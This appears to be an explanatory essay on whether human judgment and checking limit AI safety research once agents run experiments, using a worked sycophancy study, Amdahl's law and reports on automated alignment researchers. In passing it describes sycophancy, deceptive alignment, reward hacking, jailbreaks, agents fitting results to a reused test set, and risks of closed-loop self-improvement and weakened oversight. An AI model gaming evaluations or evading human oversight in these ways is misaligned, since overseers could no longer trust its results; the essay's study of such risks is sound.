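# Judgment and verification as the bottleneck when AI agents run safety experiments

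## The steps of a safety experiment and which ones agents now do

A safety experiment tests whether an AI system behaves as intended, or whether a method for making it do so works. For example, researchers might test whether a chatbot will help with a dangerous request, or whether a change in training removes an unwanted behavior. As in other machine learning research, they train or prompt a model under controlled conditions, score its answers and compare the scores. Until a few years ago people wrote nearly all the code for this work, but AI agents now write much of it. An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) that works through a task by itself, writing and running code and using tools over many steps.

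Researchers disagree about what will limit safety research once agents run the experiments. Many say human judgment, since somebody still has to choose the question, check the result and decide what it means. Others expect large numbers of cheap experiments to make up for scarce judgment, or expect models to take over the judging too. Some worry more about the errors people miss however long they look than about the time checking takes. All of these positions depend on what the steps of an experiment are and how much work each one takes.

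### One study in 40 hours

In this hypothetical example, a researcher suspects that a small language model is sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear. When asked neutrally, the model says the Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon, but it agrees that the wall is visible when a user says they have always believed so. The researcher wants to test whether a training method fixes this. The numbers in the example are illustrative, including the 40 hours, a plausible working week for one person without AI help.

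*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into four activities: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which here includes writing code and collecting data), running them, and analysing the results. The sycophancy study follows much the same sequence, except that coding is separate from planning, and checking counts as a step.

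| Step | Hours | What the researcher has at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | 6 | A precise question, a measure and a plan |
| Coding | 16 | Training data, a training script, test questions, an automatic grader |
| Running and watching | 8 | Six newly trained models and 10,500 graded answers |
| Analysis | 5 | Rates, charts and a draft of the findings |
| Checking and deciding | 5 | A verdict on the result and a choice of what to do next |

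Scoping means turning a vague concern into a precise question and an experiment that could answer it. For example, "Is the model sycophantic?" becomes "Of the factual questions the model answers correctly when asked neutrally, how many does it get wrong after the user states a wrong answer?" The researcher also decides what to compare. Here, one group of models gets extra training on conversations in which an assistant politely keeps to a correct answer under pressure. A control group gets the same amount of extra training on ordinary conversations, so that extra training alone cannot explain a difference. Each group has three models that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training, because two training runs with the same setup rarely give the same results.

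Most of what can go wrong here will never show up in the data. A model that learned to contradict everybody would score well on this measure, so the researcher adds a version of each question in which the user states the right answer and the model should agree. If she doesn't think of that, no later step will reveal the omission. Her question may also miss the real concern, because the main harm to users may come from praise for bad essays and business plans. A method that stops the model from agreeing with wrong trivia answers could leave that praise unchanged.

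Coding takes the most time. She assembles 500 factual questions in three versions (neutral, user wrong, user right), produces the training conversations, adapts a training script and sets up a grader, a second language model that labels each answer. Crashes slow her down but do little harm, because she notices them. The dangerous bugs are those that let the code run and produce plausible numbers. For example, some test questions might also appear in the training conversations, so that the treated models have already seen the answers. Or the grader might count "You make a good point, but it was 1969" as agreement.

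Running and watching means starting the six training runs, following their progress, restarting any that fail, and then giving 1,500 prompts to each of the six trained models and the original, for a total of 10,500 answers. If a machine fails halfway through a run, she might end up testing a half-trained model. She might also restart one run with last week's settings, so that the two groups differ in more than their training data.

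In the analysis she computes a sycophancy rate for each model:

S = W / R

R is the number of neutral questions that the model answers correctly, and W is the number of those R questions on which it switches to the user's wrong answer. Suppose a typical control model has R = 400 and W = 152, or 38 percent, and a typical treated model has R = 400 and W = 88, or 22 percent. The treatment appears to work, but the gap may be due to luck if the analyst tried ten combinations of choices and reported the one with the widest gap. These choices include which ambiguous questions to drop, how to word the grader's instructions, and which saved copy of each model to test. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, lists results picked after the fact from many attempts as a danger, alongside weak baselines and runs that nobody can reproduce.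 Using the original model instead of the control group would be a weak baseline here.

The researcher spends the last five hours verifying the result and deciding what to do about it. Verification means checking that a reported result is correct and supports the conclusion drawn from it. She reads a hundred graded answers herself, searches for overlap between training and test questions, and retrains one model from scratch. If the drop from 38 to 22 percent holds up, she still has to decide whether it justifies a larger study, a change to a real product, or nothing at all. She can approve a false result because the chart looks as she hoped, or drop a good method because one seed gave a poor result.

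### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and judgment

A task is crisp if it has clear success criteria that experts agree on, and fuzzy if it doesn't. Computing S from a file of graded answers is crisp, and so is making the training script run twice as fast without changing its output. Deciding whether 500 trivia questions are a fair stand-in for the behaviour that users complain about is fuzzy, and competent researchers could disagree about it.

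Fuzzy tasks become hard to supervise when human judgment of them is systematically wrong. For example, if a researcher hires people to rate whether answers are flattering, and the raters like being agreed with, their ratings will share a bias. Hiring more raters averages out careless mistakes but doesn't remove that bias.

Research judgment, which researchers often call taste, is the ability to decide which questions matter, which results to trust and when to give up. In the sycophancy study it matters most in the first six hours and the last five. The 29 hours in between are execution, which means coding, running and routinely analyzing an experiment whose question and design are already set.

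The hours make the boundary between well-specified work and judgment look clearer than it is. Writing a grader is a well-specified task, but it includes a small judgment about what counts as agreement. When an agent writes the grader, the agent makes that judgment, and the researcher may never learn that one was needed.

### What agents do as of late 2026

The most detailed figures on how much of this work agents do come from Anthropic and concern its own Claude models. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company's newest official description, in its August 2026 Risk Report, is less precise, crediting Claude with a "large majority" of merged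 production code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Merged code is code that has entered the company's shared, permanent software. Much of the code in a study like the sycophancy one is never merged, because a researcher writes a script, uses it for a week and throws it away. The relevant figure for such code is Claude's share when scripts and experimental code are counted, which Anthropic's leaders have put at 90 percent or more, according to a footnote. That is an estimate, whereas the 80 percent comes from tracing individual lines. The company considers the traced figure conservative, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from automatic generators rather than people.

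Neither percentage measures how much faster research goes. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity over quality. If an agent writes 600 lines where a person would have written 200, the count goes up and the researcher has more code to read.

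In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The main result, as Campbell (2026) reported for Engadget in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, was that Claude "leads" about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how large a part AI played. Separate Claude models rated the answers on a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, AI working alone. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise.

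By August 2026, more than 90 percent of the work was at the level of collaboration with AI or above, and the share that Claude led had risen to 26 percent from under 1 percent in February. None of it reached full autonomy. Claude models both gathered the evidence and gave the grades, so the grading may have been lenient, as in any self-assessment, but lenience alone is unlikely to explain so steep a rise.

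METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Most of the speed-up came from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential material, removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

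These figures cover all AI research and development, including safety work, but the tasks within the 29 hours are much the same in either case, and there is more direct evidence for several of them. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and having it make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends on how slow the starting code was, so the comparison with a person on the same code is more informative than the 52-fold figure.

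On running and analyzing experiments, the same essay cites CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must rerun everything and confirm the results. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. There is less evidence on live runs, and earlier in 2026 Chan and colleagues judged that data on how well AI monitors and troubleshoots training runs remained limited. Anthropic describes one case, which it selected itself. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, when people would normally have needed two to three days.

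METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a task can be before agents fail at it. METR pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A 16-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the task, and the agent usually finishes much sooner than a person would. The agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

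By this measure, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 12 hours a year after that. METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reanalyzed the data, treating the human times as uncertain where METR had treated them as exact. The doubling time, about four months, changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The hours themselves are less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

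The coding step of the sycophancy study takes 16 hours, about as long as the longest tasks METR could measure in May. The comparison is loose because the people METR timed came to each task without background, and a researcher who knows her own codebase would finish the same task sooner. She would also split the step into the question set, the training script and the grader before handing it over, and each part is well within an agent's reach.

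METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, well specified and automatically scorable. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. In November 2026 METR moved to a new set of tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used to measure the latest public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, describes the additions as far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Gains on checkable work continued exponentially, while models remained weaker at work that called for judgment. One task, close to what the researcher does in her first six hours, was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found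 none of the models' designs useful.

Agents can therefore do most of the 29 hours of execution in a 40-hour study like this one, while the six hours of scoping and the five of checking and deciding still depend heavily on a person. Anthropic has had Claude agents propose and run their own alignment experiments on a problem that people chose, and it reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck in its engineering. Execution still uses computing power, and someone has to write the instructions, but Anthropic describes the human time it takes as "almost nothing".

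## The view that human judgment and checking become the limit

According to one widely held view, human judgment sets the pace of safety research once agents run the experiments, and faster or more numerous agents will add little until people can choose questions and check results faster. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), David Africa applies this argument mainly to choosing and formulating questions. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the Anthropic Institute puts as much weight on checking what agents produce.

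### Africa's four categories of research

Africa lists five properties that decide how quickly AI automates a research task:

- whether someone can check the output cheaply
- whether the task is well specified
- how quickly the work gives feedback
- how much training data exists for that kind of work
- how many fields the task combines

By these criteria, writing the automatic grader for the sycophancy study is easy to automate. The researcher can compare its labels with a hundred of her own, the instructions fit on a page, a trial run takes minutes, models have been trained on huge numbers of similar scripts, and the task requires little beyond programming. Choosing trivia questions as the measure of sycophancy is much harder to automate. That choice is difficult to check, a mistake might surface only when users complain months later, and the choice requires knowledge of psychology and the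 product as well as machine learning.

Because the five properties tend to go together, Africa sorts research into four categories, which he labels A to D.

| Category | Example from alignment research | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Specified execution | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Near-full automation of most such tasks within 6 to 12 months |
| B. Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Continuing gains, probably slower in theory than in experiments |
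| C. Formalization | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | Perhaps a twofold gain from AI as a brainstorming partner, with no leap within 18 months |
| D. Strategic judgment | Deciding which research directions deserve the effort | Help at the margins; the last category that AI will automate |

In deceptive alignment, the example for category C, a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. A model can easily suggest twenty definitions of it, but Africa claims that a person still has to recognize which one captures the danger, because a test built on the wrong definition will run without errors and measure something else.

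Africa's evidence gets thinner as the categories get harder. For specified execution he cites benchmarks and METR's time horizons. For open-ended work he cites Google DeepMind's research on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. A strong team with access to automation still moved slowly on that research because it kept meeting obstacles that were hard to foresee, such as juries whose members tended to make the same mistakes. For formalization he reports that three of the five research agendas his team follows explicitly lacked the right crisp questions, and he calls the quantitative evidence "Thin!" For strategic judgment he relies mostly on the fact that people who expected AI to automate experiments had not claimed that it would choose research directions too. One person he consulted guessed that AI's opinions might be as good as people's by the end of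 2026, which Africa considered highly speculative. METR's finding in November that none of the models' designs for new evaluations were useful fits his forecast so far, though the 18 months run until September 2027.

Africa therefore writes that the field should stop funding "implementation capacity", meaning people whose main job is to build and run experiments that others have designed. It should instead pay for senior researchers with good taste and for tools that let them direct many agents. He wants his own team to focus on formalization and strategy, and grantmakers and universities to fund open-ended technical work and formalization. He also recommends, with low confidence, hiring large numbers of people for their taste. One reason for caution, included in his notes, is a remark by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that people who can carry out projects intelligently are themselves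 in short supply.

According to Africa, the forecast would fail if a tool could quickly turn a proposed definition into testable predictions, because formalization would then be quick to check and therefore easier to automate. It would also fail if taste turned out to be ordinary reasoning and search that people do by intuition.

### The Anthropic Institute's account

The Institute bases its conclusion on the company's own engineering. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026. Once the two are equally good, Anthropic expects people to stop writing code and only review it. If they can't review as fast as Claude writes, review will delay the work that depends on it, and Anthropic reports that this has started to happen. The company also has far more ideas, tools and simulations than its staff can pursue. They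 now have to decide which experiments are worth running as well as which results to trust, and according to the essay, people are still better than Claude at both.

The essay gives no figures for how long changes wait for review or how many ideas go unexplored. Anthropic also sells coding agents, so it has some reason to describe them as so productive that people can't keep up. But the admission is a little awkward for the company, because a review backlog means that customers will get less from the agents than the volume of code suggests.

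Anthropic argues in the essay that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, people who set the direction and leave the rest to Claude will each steer far more work than before, so it doesn't conclude that progress will stall. Stated carefully, the bottleneck argument predicts a limit on the gain. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, which gives that limit.

### Amdahl's law and the 40-hour study

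Gene Amdahl, a computer scientist, presented his argument in 1967 to show how little extra processors help a program if part of it can't use them. The same arithmetic works for any job with several steps. Suppose a job takes T hours, and a new tool makes a fraction f of it s times faster. The rest of the job still takes (1 − f)T hours, while the faster part now takes fT/s. The new total is T × ((1 − f) + f/s). Dividing the old time by the new one gives:

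speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows, f/s shrinks toward zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − f), which it can't exceed however fast the tool becomes.

In the sycophancy study, execution takes 29 of the 40 hours, so f = 29/40, or 0.725. If agents reduce those hours to zero, the researcher still spends 6 hours on scoping and 5 on checking and deciding, so her speedup is 40/11, or about 3.6.

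That calculation assumes she can check the agent's work as quickly as her own, which is doubtful. When she wrote the grader herself, she did some of the checking along the way, because she saw the odd answers and knew which shortcuts she had taken. With an agent's code, she has to find these afterward. If checking grows from 5 hours to 15, the study takes 21 hours and the gain falls to 40/21, or about 1.9 times.

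| Execution becomes | Total with 5 hours of checking | Speedup | Total with 15 hours of checking | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 25.5 hours | 1.6 | 35.5 hours | 1.1 |
| 10 times faster | 13.9 hours | 2.9 | 23.9 hours | 1.7 |
| 100 times faster | 11.3 hours | 3.5 | 21.3 hours | 1.9 |
| free | 11 hours | 3.6 | 21 hours | 1.9 |

She gets nearly all of the gain by the time execution is ten times faster. After that, a much better coding agent saves her only two or three more hours, less than the ten extra hours she spends checking. She would lose time overall only if checking took more than 34 hours, since 6 + 34 is the original 40.

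The same numbers illustrate why Africa expects good judgment to become more valuable. A more experienced researcher might scope the study in three hours instead of six. When the study takes 40 hours, this saves 3 of them and lets her finish 8 percent more studies. If execution takes none of her time and checking takes 5 hours, it cuts the study from 11 hours to 8, which lets her finish 38 percent more. Her skill is the same in both cases, but it has a larger effect in the second because scoping makes up more of the study's hours.

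### Ten results and two checks

Amdahl's law describes one study at a time, but agents can run many at once. Suppose they produce ten results a week, and a senior researcher, who needs 15 hours to check each one properly, can check two. The number of checked results stays at two a week whether the agents produce ten or a hundred.

If she insists on checking everything, the backlog grows by eight results a week. After 13 weeks it holds 104, a year's work for her at two a week. She could instead use the other eight results each week unchecked. If one result in five is wrong, the agents produce two wrong results a week, and checking two of the ten at random catches 0.4 of them on average and misses 1.6. Or she could spend three of her 30 hours on each result. That is less time than she gave her own study, for work she knows less well, so she might read some graded answers but wouldn't retrain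 a model from scratch.

Most people in her position would choose which results to check, and choosing well helps a great deal. A result that will change a product deserves the 15 hours more than one that only suggests another experiment. But she has to choose before she knows which results are wrong. If she checks only the ones that surprise her, she will miss errors that match her expectations.

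There are signs of such a queue inside Anthropic. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees in August, and concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck on agents' output. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune, in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, that agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. That figure exaggerates the problem because it includes the hours when a session is left open overnight, as Neely (2026) pointed out in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*. An idle agent also costs very little, and the waiting is a loss only if the person would have done something useful with the answer sooner.

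### Narayanan's defense of the bottleneck

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, thinks the bottleneck will last and is glad of it, whereas most people who describe it want to remove it. In September 2026 he wrote a note about Anthropic's chart of how much of its research and development Claude leads. Some readers took the chart's steep rise as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. Narayanan replied that handing tasks to AI is different from automating a whole process, and that automating a process is different from making faster progress.

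He expects AI to take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people to do the work between the tasks, which is hard to formalize but still essential. In the sycophancy study, this might mean noticing that the grader has a judgment built into it, or warning a product team that the result covers only trivia questions. Neither would appear on a list of tasks, but the study could mislead people without them.

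His main precedent is software. He observes that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers, they ship only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) had examined the profession in detail in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, and identified three real bottlenecks: deciding what to build, verifying and being accountable for it, and the deep understanding that both require (quoted in Willison, 2026). All three have close equivalents in a safety experiment.

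Narayanan's group has found that agents lack creativity and judgment in open-ended research, but he sets this aside because models might overcome it soon. He relies instead on how work is organized, and accepts that the software precedent is no guarantee. The weakness in his argument is that he doesn't say how much work lies between the tasks. If that work takes 11 hours of a 40-hour study, the maximum speedup is 3.6 times, and if it takes one hour, the maximum is 40 times. A human bottleneck would persist in both cases.

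He thinks the bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control. In his view, they don't need to approve every step, as long as someone can see what is happening and intervene at enough points, and developers invest in human understanding. He worries about a closed loop in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement, and thinks regulators should target that rather than the amount of computing power a developer uses. He approves of OpenAI's statement that it should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can do so safely.

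This defense depends on the people at those points noticing when something is wrong. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the presence of an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable. They write that developers tell users to audit and double-check but provide almost none of the means to do it, and that long use of AI weakens the critical thinking that checking requires. Their position paper draws on earlier research on automation and doesn't measure this mechanism in AI safety work. Some Anthropic employees also worry that they are losing the deeper skills they need to write and criticize code.

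A related problem with Africa's funding advice is that researchers usually acquire judgment by running experiments, including many that fail, and they do this in the junior jobs he would stop funding. Anthropic has already reduced junior hiring, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, from 27 percent of technical hires in early 2025 to 9 percent in the latest count. Hiring experienced people is a reasonable response to a shortage of judgment, but if every employer does it, the shortage may be worse in ten years.

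### Fixed steps, fixed checking and unaided people

The ceiling of 3.6 times, or 1.9, depends on the assumptions that the study keeps the same steps in the same proportions, that each result needs a fixed amount of checking, and that people check without help from AI.

People change how they work when one step becomes much faster, so the ratio of code to other work is unlikely to stay the same. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code implies for research. Suppose researchers once spent half their time coding, and every hour of other work requires a fixed amount of code. If coding took no time, they could do twice as much other work and would need only twice as much code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much, so either they found uses for code that needed less thought, or much of the extra code was worth little.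 Kwa leans toward the first explanation and estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree because agents write longer code for the same job, and people now ask for scripts they would never have bothered to write by hand.

The computer scientist John Gustafson made a similar objection to Amdahl's law in 1988. He argued that people use faster machines to tackle bigger problems. The sycophancy researcher might use 30 models in each group instead of three, along with more questions and more training methods. If this made execution ten times larger, the study would take 301 hours by hand, with 290 hours of execution plus her 11 hours. Agents that work ten times faster would bring it back to 40 hours, about 7.5 times faster than by hand. She would get a more precise answer, but she wouldn't learn that trivia questions were the wrong measure,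 and the larger study is unlikely to be worth 7.5 small ones.

Economists treat this as a question of how well one kind of work can replace another. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models the effect of AI on a field as depending on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Amdahl's law includes the first two as f and s. In effect, it sets the strength of the bottlenecks to its maximum by assuming that no amount of extra execution can make up for missing judgment. Comparing many inexpensive experiments with a few well-chosen ones would show how close safety research is to that extreme.

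The amount of checking varies too. On tasks with clearly measurable results, automatic scoring can do much of it. The Decoder reported that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has urged researchers to remove themselves as the bottleneck by letting agents run without waiting for the next instruction. He doesn't expect the gains to carry over smoothly to areas where results are harder to measure, and he finds models worse in those areas. Checks can also cover several results at once. If each of ten studies takes 15 hours to check, and 10 of those hours go into a grader and test questions that all ten share, then checking them all takes 60 hours instead of 150. But a mistake in the shared grader could spoil all ten. The most direct evidence on whether 5 hours, 15 or some other number is realistic comes from records of how long people spend reviewing agents' work and which errors they miss.

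The queue example also assumes the researcher can do only two checks a week, though better tools could raise that number. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the methods for dividing, coordinating and combining work as a separate input to research. It suggests that these methods have usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers and money has limited research more. Automation could reverse that if the number of agents grows faster than the ability to organize them.

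AI can also do some of the checking. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes to its code before they merge. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents, which good engineers had missed. This doesn't necessarily reduce the checking a person must do by a third, because she doesn't know which bugs the reviewer missed, and about two thirds would still have got through. The bugs in that analysis had also caused visible failures, whereas a flawed experiment can produce results that look fine.

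Willison finds that AI now helps him decide and verify, and that his own deep understanding of the problem is what remains valuable. If models did all the checking, the study would need a person only for the six hours of scoping, and the maximum speedup would rise to 40/6, or about 6.7 times. Models would have to scope studies too for it to rise further. Anthropic has begun to test a small part of that skill by measuring whether Claude can pick a better next step than a researcher who took a wrong turn. Other groups have tested how well models choose and design whole experiments.

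## The view that many cheap experiments make up for scarce judgment

If experiments took few resources, researchers could run many more of them and worry less about choosing each one well. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, makes this argument in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He accepts that alignment research as a whole is a fuzzy task, and that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. But he thinks models could get around this by trying many things, including some that a researcher with better taste would have rejected, and the team could then filter the findings. Models could also replicate the most interesting results many times to build confidence in them.

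Leike expects a large gain even if nobody ever automates taste, because his team could still hand over all the engineering. He says that decisions based on taste take only a very small fraction of the team's time. If that fraction were 5 percent, Amdahl's law would allow a 20-fold speedup, compared with 3.6-fold in the sycophancy study. However, his estimate covers only the time people spend deciding and leaves out the time they would spend checking results. He also mentions an informal poll from around November 2025, in which alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools. A team that does the same work with 75 percent of its people is 1.33 times as productive, so the answers imply that the managers thought the tools made their teams roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. Agents have improved considerably since then.

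The argument for running many experiments is partly arithmetic. Suppose a researcher with excellent judgment picks ideas that work one time in five and has time to test five. Her chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. Agents that test 100 ideas, each with a one in fifty chance of working, have a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

The agents' successes are only useful if somebody can pick them out. If the test wrongly passes one bad idea in twenty, about five bad ideas will pass along with the two good ones. Repeating the test would remove nearly all of the five if they passed by luck. But if the test has a flaw, such as a grader that counts stubbornness as honesty, a bad idea that benefits from the flaw will pass every time. A commenter on Leike's post made the related point that many copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they can't correct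 each other as independent research groups do.

### Nine agents, a weak teacher and a strong student

Anthropic tried this approach on weak-to-strong supervision, a problem with an unusually clear score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu, Leike and colleagues, April 2026) reports the results of having Claude agents work on it.

People may one day have to train AI systems that are more capable than they are, using feedback that contains human mistakes. The study imitates this with two small open models. The weaker one, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, is the teacher and labels training examples, sometimes wrongly. The stronger one, Qwen3-4B-Base, is the student and learns from those labels. The goal is a training method that makes the student better than its teacher. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

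The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (P − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's performance, C is the strong model's performance when it learns from correct labels, and P is the strong model's performance when it learns from the teacher's labels using the method under test. For example, if accuracy is 60 percent for W, 80 percent for C, and 65 percent for P, the PGR is 5/20, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels.

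Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which Anthropic calls automated alignment researchers (AARs), then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace and access to a server that returned scores, and the agents shared findings and code. After five days and 800 cumulative agent-hours, their best method had reached 0.97. The work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

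The agents had some advantages in this comparison. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours. These two were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test data had in effect become a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods, so part of the 0.97 may come from fitting that data.

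Still, the agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. One method, Overlap Density, scored 0.75 by using the strong model's internal representations to find similar examples, then training mainly on those whose labels agreed with their neighbors' labels. Wen and colleagues describe the method as alien. They suggest that if taste just means picking directions that turn out well, researchers may need diversity more than taste. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), likewise suggests that agents might "brute force" their way to findings that would otherwise take a researcher with very good taste.

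"Brute force" is a slightly misleading description of what the agents did. During development, the team had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse with it. Many of the ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and agents committed to them wasted computing power that they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results. Agents without a fixed workflow ran small tests of an idea before training a model in full, and they could read the logs of a failed run, fix the fault and try again. The team didn't repeat these development runs at full scale, but the results suggest that the 0.97 came from many trials combined with some judgment by the agents about what to try next.

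People also gave each agent a different starting point, such as using interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internal workings) or changing the weight of some training examples. These suggestions were deliberately vague, but without them the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing directions was the only meaningful role people had played in the research. But people also chose the problem and built the test.

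The researchers tested whether the results held elsewhere by applying the agents' two best methods to new kinds of data, changing only the settings. The best method scored 0.94 on judging answers to math problems and 0.47 on judging code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on math but made results worse on code. It relied on the strong model's guesses before any training, and those were much less accurate for code.

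The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested in production. Wen and colleagues suspect that they got too little information out of the larger model because they tried only one simple way of asking for its preferences. They also conclude that the agents tend to come up with ideas that exploit features of the particular data and models they worked with.

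### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

A follow-up in August 2026 was closer to ordinary safety work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten problems, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination, privacy violations and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small open model. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and the agents continued until their scores stopped improving or 48 hours had passed.

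The score was the share of the safety gap that a method closed. If an untrained model gave in to users on 38 percent of questions and the trained one on 22 percent, the method would have closed 16 of the 38 points, or 42 percent. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined them with a geometric mean, so a poor result on any one lowered the score sharply. A method that closed 80, 80 and 5 percent of the gap on three benchmarks would score 32 percent, compared with an ordinary average of 55 percent.

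Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the share of the gap closed ranged from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking. On all ten problems, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers then selected for further tests kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also nearly always did better than the untrained model in Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations that tempt another to misbehave.

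The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check could catch only large drops. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. With only 200 test questions, drops of that size were within the margin of error.

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the problems. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. Chen's team implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do this.

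The agents also cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one idea that took a researcher eight hours. The $4 covers only model fees, whereas the $22 in the April study included computing power for experiments.

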